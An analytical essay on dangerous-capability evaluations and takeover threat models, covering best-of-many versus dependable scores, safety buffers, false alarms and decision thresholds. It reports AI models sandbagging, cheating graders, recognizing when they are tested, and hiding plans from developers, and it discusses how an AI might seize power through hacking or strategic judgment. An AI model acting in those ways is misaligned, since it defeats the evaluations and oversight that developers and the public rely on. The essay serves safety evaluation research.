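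Taking the best of many attempts also makes a false success more likely. If a grader wrongly passes one bad attempt in a hundred, a model with no skill will almost certainly get a pass in 1,000 attempts. AISI found that models also cheat, so somebody has to inspect the successes as well as the failures.

Extra attempts help less when an AI can't check its work. Suppose it drafts ten plans for winning over a hostile minister, and each has a 10% chance of being good. There is a 65% chance that at least one is good, but if the AI can't tell which, it has to pick at random, and its chance of success is 10%, the same as with a single plan. Now suppose it can judge a plan correctly 80% of the time, and keeps drafting until it approves of one. The plan it chooses will be good about 31% of the time, and drafting a thousand more would not help. Its chance of success depends on how well it judges plans,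 so the score that matters is how often the first plan it acts on is good.

Some persuasion can be checked. An AI that asks 1,000 officials for the same favor finds out who grants it. If it needs only one of them to agree, scoring the AI by its best attempt is fair, but only until the officials who refused tell each other about the requests.

Scoring a model on its best try can give a very different result from requiring it to succeed every time, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try and 100% when credited for the best of four tries. When a model had to get every variant in a family right on every try,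 the five averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between these last two scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

The errors also cluster in certain families of questions. If a model had an independent 97% chance of answering each question correctly, it would answer all four variants correctly on all four tries only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The clustering raises the actual figure to 85.8%. Vision questions accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on them than on text questions.

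The exam probably makes models look less dependable than they are on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The gap may also be shrinking. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* mentions significant progress by the leading models over six months.

The 100% score is the relevant one for an AI attacking software with unlimited retries, while the dependable score is the relevant one for an AI hiding a plan from its developer for months. If the plan had 50 moments at which an elementary slip would expose it, an AI with 97% reliability at each would get through all of them about 22% of the time. A tester who does not know whether the narrow-skill view or the judgment view is right should publish both scores, because people who hold the narrow-skill view will mostly want the 100% score and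 people who hold the judgment view will mostly want the dependable one.

### Models that hold back or recognize the test

A model can also score badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites one study in which leading models selectively underperformed when told to, and another in which some models did so without being told. Neither study shows how often this happens in the evaluations that developers rely on.

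There is more evidence that models recognize tests. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI said in December 2026 that its models get better at this with every generation, and that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. It drew on a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how six models respected warnings in a safety test with how they behaved in similar real coding sessions. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test runs and 5% to 24% of the real sessions.

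All six models did worse in the test than in real cases, by 10 to 37 points, although the usual worry is that a model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching. Their success depended on what they guessed the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they worked out that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions. The study measured behavior more than ability, and the test cases only approximately matched the real ones. But it suggests that a model trying its best could fail a capability test because it misunderstood what was being tested.

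Evaluators with an answer key can sometimes detect sandbagging. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that knows nothing should get about 25 right. A score of 10 would be so unlikely by chance that the model must be recognizing right answers and avoiding them. Neuropsychologists have long used this reasoning to detect patients who exaggerate an impairment. But the small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* did not avoid the right answers in this way when told to do badly, so a low score that isn't clearly below chance doesn't prove that a model tried to do well.

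A tester who is suspicious enough could read any low score as a sign of hidden ability. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous ability is hidden. If testers never accept a low score as evidence that a skill is missing, they have little reason to run the test.

### Why judgment tests go wrong in other ways

Most of the errors described so far lower the score on a checkable test, with cheating as the main exception. On a test graded by judgment, errors can raise the score or lower it. Graders can give a fluent answer more credit than it deserves, much as volume helped the AI in the persuasion experiments, and can give a good plan too little because it looks odd. Repeat grading removes only some of this noise, since graders are inconsistent even when they regrade answers they have already marked.

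Sandbagging is also much harder to catch when there is no answer key. A mediocre five-year plan could come from a mediocre planner or from a good one that is holding back. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) raises the same concern about safety work such as security reviews, where an overseer usually checks the result without knowing the truth. Forecasting is a partial exception because the outcomes eventually become known. But a model could still hide its forecasting skill by keeping its probabilities close to 50%, which would look like ordinary caution.

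Better elicitation also helps less here. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on hacking challenges rose with spending, but more expensive runs did not reliably do better at investigating past attacks. The extra money often paid for further searches after the agent had already missed the key piece of evidence. Those investigations had right answers to check against. Strategy lacks them, so a tester may not notice that elicitation has failed. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that, without correct labels, a method's failure can go unnoticed until it becomes catastrophic.

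A low judgment score is therefore weaker evidence of a missing skill than a low hacking score from an equally careful test. This is a problem for anyone who holds the judgment view and hopes to be reassured by low judgment scores.

### Before accepting a low score

A developer that wants to treat a low score as a missing skill should be able to show four things:

1. **It tried hard to get a better score.** The developer discloses the prompts, tools, token limit and number of attempts, and raises the budget until the score levels off. Someone reads the failed runs to look for bugs, refusals and near misses. If another team could quickly improve the score, the effort was too small.
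2. **A fine-tuned copy does badly too.** The developer trains a copy of the model on similar tasks and tests it again. Failure after such training makes a stronger case, though *Exploration Hacking* (2026) cautions that a model might hold back during the training as well. For strategic judgment this check is weak, because few good training tasks exist.
3. **The result survives repetition.** The developer varies the wording and the targets, and reports the best and the dependable scores separately. If there were no successes, it states the highest success rate that the failures still allow.
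4. **Outside testers get a similar result.** They need a version of the model without safeguards, and enough time and computing power to do their own elicitation. They also need realistic conditions, which have become harder to provide. After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most of its testing around the start of October with tighter controls on internet access. Those controls protect the public, but they may also leave a model with fewer tools than a real attacker would have.

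## Setting thresholds while the disagreement is unresolved

A developer has to set thresholds before researchers agree on what takeover requires. It can start by working out when its alarms would go off under each hypothesis. Suppose it has two accurate tests, one of checkable skill and one of strategic judgment, and each triggers an alarm when the model reaches the level takeover would need.

| What takeover needs | Alarm from the test of checkable skill | Alarm from the test of judgment |
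|---|---|---|
| Checkable skill alone | On time | Never, if the AI takes over before its judgment improves |
| Both | Early, if judgment arrives later | On time, if judgment arrives last |
| Judgment alone | Never, if the AI stays poor at hacking; early, if it learned to hack first | On time |

Neither test is on time in every row, so a developer that relies on only one is assuming that a particular hypothesis is true. In the middle row, danger begins when the AI acquires whichever skill it lacked. For current models that is probably judgment, since two of them have already solved AISI's hardest hacking range. A hacking alarm that has already gone off would give no further warning as judgment improved. The right-hand column is optimistic, because real judgment tests are slow and noisy and nobody knows which score would indicate danger.

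### Averaging over the hypotheses

The developer can give each hypothesis a weight, meaning the probability that it is true, and average over all three. It should act when

p > C / L,

where p is the averaged probability that the model has dangerous capability, C is the cost of acting, and L is the loss that acting would avert if the model does have it. Karnofsky counts the delay or restriction of useful applications as part of the cost, which can make C large.

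The numbers in this example are illustrative. The model has a 0.5 probability of having reached the dangerous level of checkable skill and a 0.05 probability of having reached the dangerous level of judgment, and the two are independent. An undecided tester spreads the weights fairly widely, while a sceptic thinks checkable skill alone would almost certainly not be enough for takeover.

| Hypothesis | Chance the model is dangerous if it is true | Undecided tester: weight × chance | Sceptic: weight × chance |
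|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable skill alone is enough | 0.5 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 |
| Both are needed | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | 0.5 × 0.025 = 0.0125 | 0.78 × 0.025 = 0.0195 |
| Judgment alone is enough | 0.05 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 |
| Total | | 0.1725 | 0.0395 |

The two make different decisions only if the cost ratio C / L is between 0.0395 and 0.1725, which means the loss averted is between about 6 and 25 times the cost. The developer needs to settle the disagreement only for safeguards in that range. Both would adopt a safeguard that averts 50 times its cost and reject one that averts only twice its cost.

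L depends on the chance that a capable model would attempt takeover, because safeguards prevent nothing if it would never have tried. Let a be the chance of an attempt, H the expected harm from an attempt, and s the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent. Then L = a × s × H. Suppose H is 200 times the cost of acting and s is 50%. If a is 10%, the cost ratio (the cost of acting divided by L) is 0.1, so the undecided tester would act and the sceptic would not. If a is 50%, the ratio is 0.02 and both would act. If a is 2%, the ratio is 0.5 and neither would act.

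The decision can therefore depend as much on a model's inclinations as on its skills, and evidence about inclinations is poor because models often recognize tests. The chance of an attempt may also differ between hypotheses. A model that is skilled at hacking but has bad judgment might try too soon, while a good strategist might wait. If the chance does differ, the developer should multiply each row of the table by its own loss before adding the rows.

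Gekker and colleagues argue that evaluators should agree on thresholds while they design a test, not after the results are in. The same should apply to the weights and the cost ratio. At a ratio of 0.1, the undecided tester could avoid acting by moving about 0.15 of weight from "checkable skill alone" to "both." A developer with a model ready for release could easily talk itself into a change of that size. New evidence should still change the weights, preferably in ways the developer wrote down beforehand.

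*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses a nearly identical rule to calculate how much testing a developer needs before it can trust a clean result. For example, a regulator might start out thinking a model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and consider an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay. That regulator would need at least 915 clean trials if an unsafe model does harm in 1% of trials, and at least 92,097 if it does harm in 0.01%. A developer could run 915 hacking trials in a few days, but most judgment tests have fewer than 100 items.

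### When the two skills go together

Hacking and judgment are probably not independent, since a larger model may be better at both and training on one may transfer to the other. In the example, correlation changes only the row where takeover needs both. If every model with dangerous judgment also had the checkable skill, the chance of having both would rise from 0.025 to 0.05. The undecided tester's total would rise only slightly, to 0.185, but the sceptic's would rise to 0.059, because the sceptic puts most of the weight on that row.

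Correlation between the skills matters more once the test result is known. If the model passes the checkable test and the skills are independent, the chance of dangerous judgment stays at 0.05, and the totals become 0.335 for the undecided tester and 0.069 for the sceptic. If dangerous judgment never occurs without checkable skill, a pass doubles its chance to 0.1, and the totals become 0.37 and 0.118. At a cost ratio of 0.1, the sceptic would act only in the correlated case.

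If the model fails the checkable test and judgment is independent of checkable skill, the total is 0.01 for both people, all of it from the possibility that judgment alone is enough. If models never have judgment without checkable skill, the total is zero. A sceptic who expects strong transfer between skills should therefore take hacking scores more seriously than one who expects no transfer.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks to track such dependencies. A Bayesian network is a diagram that links variables and gives the probability of each one given the ones that influence it, so a new result for one variable also changes the estimates for the others. The example above is a very small Bayesian network. Jackson and colleagues object to yes-or-no cut-offs, under which a developer treats a model just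 below the line as safe and one just above it as risky. They prefer estimates that change gradually with the evidence. Their method suits this problem well, but it needs an estimate of how strongly hacking and judgment are linked, and nobody has measured that.

### Combining several tests

A developer will probably want a simple rule that its staff can apply on the day the results arrive. The table compares three such rules, using the same numbers and assuming that both tests are accurate and the skills are independent.

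| Rule | Errors | Result in the example | Who would favor it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act if any test trips | Many false alarms | Acts 52.5% of the time and misses nothing; 67% of the alarms are false on the undecided tester's weights, 92% on the sceptic's | Holders of the narrow-skill view, and anyone who thinks a miss is far worse than a delay |
| Act only if all tests trip | Many misses | Acts 2.5% of the time with no false alarms; misses 86% of dangerous cases on the undecided tester's weights, 37% on the sceptic's | Holders of the judgment view, and developers for whom delay is very costly |
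| Graded action: checkable tests trigger cheap safeguards, and added signs of judgment trigger costly ones | Cheap safeguards often come too early; costly ones come too late if checkable skill is enough | Cheap safeguards half the time, costly ones 2.5% of the time | People who are unsure, and people with opposing views who need a compromise |

Tests are sometimes wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong grows as a developer adds more. Suppose ten tests err independently. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will give a false alarm about 40% of the time. If each detects a dangerous model 90% of the time, all ten will detect it only about 35% of the time.

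Requiring every test to trip has a worse problem, since nobody has agreed on what score should trip a judgment test. A developer that adopted this rule today could always avoid acting by saying the model had not met the condition.

Graded action takes advantage of the large differences in cost between safeguards. Karnofsky argues that if quick, cheap measures can deal with a risk, developers should adopt them as soon as the risk seems at all plausible. Suppose closer monitoring and tighter limits on internet access have a cost ratio of 0.01, while halting a model's use inside the company has a ratio of 0.1. After a pass on the checkable test, even the sceptic's total of 0.069 justifies the monitoring and access limits. The sceptic would also support the halt if the chance of dangerous judgment rose above about 8%. A fairly weak sign of such judgment could raise it that far, so the sceptic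 and the undecided tester disagree less about what to do than their weights suggest.

Someone who holds the narrow-skill view would object that graded action delays the disruptive safeguards until evidence of judgment appears, which may never happen. A developer could meet this objection by setting a second, higher level of checkable skill that triggers those safeguards without any sign of judgment. It could also start preparing them as soon as a model reaches the first level. Preparation is much less disruptive than a halt, and it shortens the delay if a halt becomes necessary.

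### How far below the danger level to act

If a developer waited to act until a model reached the danger level, the model would be dangerous while the developer was still building safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that nobody can run evaluations constantly, so a model might cross a threshold between tests. A *safety buffer*, the distance between the level that triggers action and the level thought dangerous, allows for both delays.

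Suppose an ability doubles every 4 months, the developer tests every 3 months, and safeguards take 6 months to put in place. In the worst case, the model reaches the trigger just after a test. The developer finds out 3 months later and finishes the safeguards 6 months after that. In those 9 months the ability doubles 2.25 times, which multiplies it by 2^2.25, or about 4.8. The trigger must be at most 1/4.8 of the danger level. If the developer thinks a model would be dangerous with a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of human work, the trigger has to be about 34 hours.

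The buffer needed depends heavily on the growth rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR currently estimates the doubling time at 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. Over the same 9 months, that interval implies a buffer between 3.3 and 6.2. Growth rates also change. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons for hacking doubled every 8 months, which would have required a buffer of about 2.2. By February, its estimate was 4.7 months. At that rate, a buffer of 2.2 would have lasted only 5.3 months, less than the 6 months the safeguards need, even if the developer had noticed the crossing immediately. Two newer models then exceeded even the faster trend.

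If progress became twice as fast, there would be twice as many doublings in 9 months, and the buffer would rise from 4.8 to about 23. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that an acceleration of about that size has already happened once. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that its calculation relied on easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. It still saw no sign of an obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

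Evaluations also take time. METR's investigation at Anthropic took eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from the report that Anthropic's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research seemed to have "already been crossed." If every evaluation took eleven weeks, the buffer in the example would have to grow from 4.8 to about 7.

The measurement can be off by more than the buffer. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the estimate's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 5.5 times the estimate. A cautious developer could compare its trigger with the top of the interval, but would then have more false alarms. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May 2026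 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time, so METR could not have accurately checked whether a model had reached a 34-hour trigger. METR has since added longer tasks.

A developer also needs a margin for elicitation, since a test score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If better elicitation could double the time horizon after the test, the buffer must also double, from 4.8 to about 9.5. Few developers publish calculations like these. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one company for referring to a "safety buffer" without saying what it is.

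### Tests that detect a crossing late

The buffer calculation assumes that the first test after a crossing will detect it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, modeled what happens if it might not. Their model has four main assumptions:

1. A single scale measures how dangerous a model is, and tests can be put in order along it.
2. Tests are more sensitive at some levels of danger than at others.
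3. A model never passes a test for a level above its true one, so there are no false alarms.
4. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test has detected, which makes it a lower bound.

If sensitivity has a constant value k, the chance that the tests have detected a crossing by the time the model is a distance x past the threshold is

1 − e^(−kx).

At the moment of crossing, x is zero, so the chance of detection is also zero. That chance rises as the model becomes more dangerous, and faster with more sensitive tests.

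Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and a model that gains one unit of danger per time step. With sensitive tests, the average delay in detecting the crossing is half a step. With tests a quarter as sensitive, the average delay is about 1.5 steps, and the tests have just under a 10% chance of never detecting the crossing. If sensitivity collapses above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build harder tests, the weaker tests miss the crossing 40% of the time. If the threshold is above the level where sensitivity collapses, both sets of tests miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

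A judgment threshold set at the level of a capable government would probably resemble that last case, because it would lie far above what current tests measure well. If evaluators moved all their tests up to the threshold, they would see no trend on the way there and could be unprepared when the alarm came. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the budget between tests near the current level of AI and tests for more severe dangers. They also find that the longer evaluators wait to build good tests, the more they must spend in a short time to have even a moderate chance of detecting danger.

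The safety buffer also has to cover the delay. If one unit of danger were one doubling of ability, an average delay of 1.5 units would raise the buffer from 2.25 doublings to 3.75, or about a 13-fold increase in ability. This is only an illustration, because nobody has worked out the sensitivity of real tests. Bova and colleagues considered using work by METR and the testing company Apollo Research as case studies, but concluded that the sensitivities were too hard to infer from the published results.

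Two of the assumptions fit strategic judgment badly. False alarms do occur, because graders can overrate a fluent plan, and a single scale of danger cannot represent a disagreement about which combination of skills is dangerous. Bova and colleagues leave combinations as an open question, although they think the greatest risks come from AI that has several dangerous abilities at once, such as long-term planning, scheming and colluding with other AIs. Neither problem changes the result that a threshold gives little protection if the tests around it are insensitive.

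### What to use in place of a buffer for judgment

A buffer calculation needs a scale, a danger level on that scale and a growth rate. METR's time horizon provides a scale for software tasks, but METR expects time horizons to differ by orders of magnitude across kinds of valuable work. Judgment has no comparable scale. A five-year plan covers 60 times as much time as a one-month plan, but nobody knows how much more judgment it takes.

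The growth rate is just as uncertain. TasteVal's two doubling times for research taste were about 3 months and 14.6 months. With 9 months between trigger and safeguards, the buffer would be a factor of 8 at the faster rate and about 1.5 at the slower one. Using the software benchmark rate instead would not help, because of the growing gap Naam describes between benchmarks and real work. If a judgment test also took a year to score, the total delay would be 21 months, and with a 3-month doubling time the trigger would have to be 128 times below the danger level. The developer would probably learn nothing from a test at that level.

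A developer can still use other triggers, such as a sudden change in results on a judgment test that it repeats in the same form. For example, models' ability to choose research questions might rise steeply.

A developer could also set the trigger at the point where models match ordinary professionals at several parts of strategic judgment, such as negotiating, allocating resources and forecasting what rivals will do. The gap in skill between an ordinary professional and a capable government would then serve as the buffer. The developer would not know how many months models would take to close that gap, but it would be acting before they reached the level it feared.

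Karnofsky suggests defining a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run. For judgment, this might be a simulated crisis lasting several months, in which the model plays against a team of experienced officials. Testers could design cheaper tests of the skills a model would need to succeed in the simulation. A model that did well in the full simulation might still fail in the real world, but the developer should assume that the danger was serious, because no better test would be available.

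A developer could also limit what AI may decide without human review, whatever its test scores. This would be especially useful if judgment alone is enough for takeover, because an AI relying on judgment would gain power from people who let it make decisions. The limits would slow down companies and governments that want AI to make decisions quickly, and would do little to stop an AI that could hack its way past them.

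### Whether early alarms wear out trust

Low thresholds produce false alarms, and people may stop listening. *The Lemoine Effect*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes how this might happen with AI. The most easily alarmed person raises the first alarm too early, and others rightly dismiss it. When the same warning comes up again, people dismiss it out of habit because they already "know" it is foolish. The name comes from Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who drew ridicule for claiming that one of the company's models was sentient.

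The best evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings comes from tornadoes, and it is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* finds that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29%. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people what they had done during recent warnings, and found that the local false alarm rate predicted whether they protected themselves. But when Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed residents of the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?*, neither the local rate nor the number of warnings made a difference. *Cry Wolf Effect?* also reports that about 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so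 hardly anyone would still take shelter if false alarms destroyed trust completely.

AI testers may be more like people who work with industrial alarms than like the public. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites studies in which operators who experienced frequent false alarms trusted the system less, reacted more slowly and responded less often. A safety team that sees the same hacking alarm for every new model could easily react the same way.

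The decision rule can include this harm. In the earlier example, acting meant losing 1 unit and averted a loss of 10. Suppose each false alarm reduces the chance that people will heed a later, real alarm, and that heeding it would also avert a loss of 10. With the undecided tester's probability of 0.1725, acting is still worthwhile if a false alarm lowers that chance by less than about 9 percentage points. The objection is therefore a good reason to raise a threshold somewhat or to make the response to an early alarm less burdensome. It would justify ignoring early signs altogether only if trust were extremely fragile.

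Research on volcanoes supports early alarms when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) applied a forecasting model to past data from Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014. They estimate that acting on the forecasts would have reduced losses by about 90%, despite 40 false alarms. But the case includes only one eruption, and the estimate assumes that people would have obeyed every warning. The best threshold is also known only in hindsight. Ardid and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a threshold that does reasonably well across a wide range of cost assumptions, which is sensible advice for AI too.

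The forum post *how much should the ideal person cry wolf* makes the same point with arithmetic. If a disaster is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to prevent one disaster. A commenter replied that the people who hear the alarm may have different stakes. A shepherd might accept 99 false alarms to save the flock, while neighbors with less to lose stop coming after ten. The same could happen with AI, because a developer bears most of the losses from a delay while everyone else bears most of the risk. A developer could therefore have good commercial reasons to ignore a threshold that is right for the public.

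Better communication can preserve some trust. The post recommends keeping track records so that people can judge a forecaster on many predictions rather than on one alarm that wasn't followed by danger. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance of danger is not wrong just because nothing happens. Ardid and colleagues suggest presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, like fire-danger ratings, rather than as predictions of an imminent eruption. Their alerts also switch off after several quiet days. On data from New Zealand's Whakaari volcano, this kept the warning active on only 7.2% of days while still giving warning of the fatal 2019 eruption.

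AI alarms would be harder to manage in this way. A volcano becomes quiet again, but a model does not lose its skills, so the alarm would stay on until the developer had shown that its safeguards worked. If a developer restricts a model and nothing bad happens, it may also be impossible to tell whether the restriction prevented a disaster or the alarm was false. People who dislike the restriction will tend to assume that the alarm was false.

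A company may suspect that a competitor is exaggerating a risk to slow it down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* analyzes two companies, each with private evidence, that must decide whether to fund a safety project and whether to share what they know. Both may keep their thresholds too high because they fear losing their position in the race, so that even compelling warnings do not lead to joint action. If companies disclose only the most alarming evidence, their rivals trust it less. Warnings are most credible when a rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. A rival can verify a hacking result, which it can try to reproduce on its own models, much more easily than an expert panel's opinion that a model has become a good strategist. An alarm about a model's strategic judgment will therefore need outside testers whom both companies trust, and the companies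 will have to agree on them before the alarm goes off.

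## Observations that would favour one view, and the testing effort they deserve

A developer that has assigned a probability to each view can update it as evidence arrives. The standard tool is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of an observation if the view is right divided by its probability if the view is wrong. The developer converts the view's starting probability into odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back into a probability.

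Suppose the narrow-skill view starts with a probability of 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. An observation that is four times as likely under the narrow-skill view as under its rivals raises the odds to about 1.71, a probability of 63%. An observation that is four times as likely under the rivals lowers the odds to about 0.11, a probability of 10%. Two independent observations that each favored the narrow-skill view four to one would raise its probability from 30% to 87%.

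If both views predicted an observation equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and nobody should change their mind, however dramatic the observation is. Not getting a result is also evidence, though often of a different strength. Suppose a result has a 60% chance if the narrow-skill view is right and a 15% chance if it is wrong. Getting the result raises a 30% credence in that view to 63%, but failing to get it lowers the credence only to about 17%, because the ratio for a failure is 40% divided by 85%.

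### Evidence about what takeover needs

The chances in this table are rough guesses. A developer should write down its own estimates before seeing any results, since almost any outcome looks predictable afterwards.

| Observation | Chance if the narrow-skill view is right | Chance if a rival view is right | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents break into a well-defended organization without human direction | 95% | 90% | 31% |
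| Agents with low judgment scores keep control there for months while defenders try to remove them | 30% | 6% | 68% |
| Skilled attacks keep failing through poor planning | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Human teams with overwhelming tools but weak strategy lose their advantage | 10% | 50% | 8% |
| A survey of history finds that technical superiority usually beat political skill | 60% | 40% | 39% |

A break-in by AI agents would provide almost no evidence for one view over the other, because even Barak and Edelman, who hold the judgment view, expected AI to surpass people at hacking. It would be much more informative if the agents kept control for months, but only if careful tests had already shown that they had poor judgment. Otherwise their success might be due to good judgment, and people on both sides could cite it as support.

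Repeated failure through poor planning would favor the judgment view. For example, agents might break in expertly and then lose their access because they attracted attention or wasted weeks on a worthless target. Someone who holds the narrow-skill view could reply that a more skilled attacker can make more mistakes and still succeed. That reply looks weak if, from one model generation to the next, hacking scores rise but the share of attacks that fail through bad planning stays the same. Investigators are also more likely to discover badly planned attacks than well-planned ones, so the table gives this observation a ratio of only two to one.

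Exercises with people could test the disagreement without waiting for dangerous AI. A team of novices would get very strong tools, such as the ability to read the other side's messages or build factories at a tenth of the usual cost. They would start with an advantage and try to hold it for several simulated years against experienced officials. A team of skilled strategists would play the same game with the same tools. If the two teams did about equally well once the tools were strong enough, strategic skill would have stopped mattering at that level.

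The strength of the tools determines which result is more informative. If the tools are overwhelming, people on both sides think the novices could win, so a victory raises the probability of the narrow-skill view only from 30% to 44%. A defeat would be surprising if that view were true, so it lowers the probability to 8%. If the tools give only a slight advantage, a victory would be the more surprising and informative result. The main weakness of such exercises is that referees decide what each tool achieves, so they could build their own opinion into the rules. Novices also have ordinary common sense about other people, which an AI with poor judgment might lack.

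Past conquests have known outcomes, but they are hard to interpret. At Omdurman in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with Maxim guns killed more than 10,000 Sudanese fighters and lost about 50 of its own men. This fits Dwarkesh's time-traveler comparison. But Britain then relied on administrators and local allies to hold Sudan for over half a century, which took political skill. In Afghanistan, the United States and its allies drove the Taliban from power within months in 2001 and had far better weapons for the next 20 years, yet the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021. However, the United States left because it lost patience, which might not happen to an AI.

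In cases like these, the side with better weapons also had a state behind it, with diplomats and a treasury, so they show what technical superiority can do when combined with at least average political skill. The technical gap was also small compared with the one Greenblatt imagines. People tend to remember the cases that suit their argument, so a useful survey would list every conflict that met a fixed standard before checking who won. Even then, a ratio of about 1.5 in either direction seems generous.

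Some observations would favour only one of the two alternatives to the narrow-skill view. Suppose an AI that was mediocre at hacking persuaded a government to hand over most of its decisions. The developer should then update all three hypotheses together, by multiplying each weight by the chance of the observation under that hypothesis and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. If the starting weights are 30% on checkable skill alone, 20% on judgment alone and 50% on both, and the chances of the observation are 5%, 20% and 5% respectively, the new weights are about 19%, 50% and 31%.

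### Whether judgment arrives with checkable skill

None of these observations show when AI will acquire judgment, which affects how much the disagreement matters. If dangerous judgment arrived within weeks of dangerous hacking skill, a developer would need the same precautions at about the same time whether takeover required both or only hacking skill. If judgment came five years later, those years would be dangerous only if hacking skill alone were enough for takeover.

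The natural indicator is the gap between checkable and judgment scores across model generations. If a tester can express both as time horizons, the gap in doublings is

G = log₂(H_c / H_j),

where H_c is the horizon on checkable tasks and H_j is the horizon on tasks that need judgment. Greenblatt's spring estimates can serve as an example. His factor of 20 between easily checked software tasks and METR's tasks is a gap of 4.3 doublings. His factor of two or three between METR's tasks and ordinary tasks inside AI companies, which tend to need more judgment, brings the whole gap to between 5.3 and 5.9 doublings. In the Redwood Research post, he added that the difference between METR's tasks and the companies' internal tasks did not seem to be growing rapidly.

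A constant gap between checkable skill and judgment would mean that both were doubling at the same rate, either because one transfers to the other or because both depend on something else, such as larger models. Judgment would still lag by 20 months if the gap were five doublings and each doubling took four months. A widening gap would mean that judgment was doubling more slowly than checkable skill, and a narrowing gap would mean the reverse.

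Two series of scores, one for software and one for strategy, are not enough to show why performance differs. Greenblatt thinks performance drops most when the AI can no longer check its own work, and that the further drop is much smaller when the developer cannot readily grade it either. If so, most of the gap between software and strategy comes from the AI's ability to correct itself, and a tester who compared only those two would attribute too much of the gap to poor judgment. Adding tasks that the developer can grade but the AI cannot check would separate the causes.

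The tasks should also be of similar length, because comparing a month of coding with an hour of negotiation would confuse the effect of length with the effect of checkability. A software project that takes months may have a checkable result but few checkable steps along the way, so training on it could be almost as hard as training on strategy.

The gap between checkable and judgment scores can shrink even if judgment is not catching up. Checkable scores stop rising when models reach the top of a test, as GPT-6 Astra did on ExploitBench, while judgment scores continue to improve. When a tester replaces an old test, it should run both versions on the same model to keep the series comparable. A developer might also train its models on the judgment test, so the tester should keep some judgment items secret. Judgment tests are also so small that a change in one generation may be noise, and a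 tester should wait for a second generation to confirm it.

Existing results are mixed. Hall and Myers found a widening gap within research itself between study design and the choice of questions. That gap would narrow if the recent three-month doubling time on TasteVal continued and carried over to other kinds of judgment.

### What the mathematical proofs add

Mathematics is a good place to look for insight in a checkable field, because a program can verify a formal proof even when the idea behind it is unusual. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and reports that the proof drew on a distant branch of mathematics and that people substantially improved the result within weeks.

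Mathematicians disagreed about how much insight the proof took. In The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, Thomas Bloom credits the model's breadth and its "superhuman levels of patience," which suggests a long search by a model that had read very widely. Will Sawin stresses that the key change of approach had not been obvious to any human. Both could be right, since a patient search can find an idea that people would call insightful.

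The October results are stronger evidence. OpenAI released 372 of them, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best answers to many optimization problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for many years. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she found much of OpenAI's proof unclear but said it contains a completely new construction. A program had certified the proof before, as far as Aaronson could tell, any person understood it.

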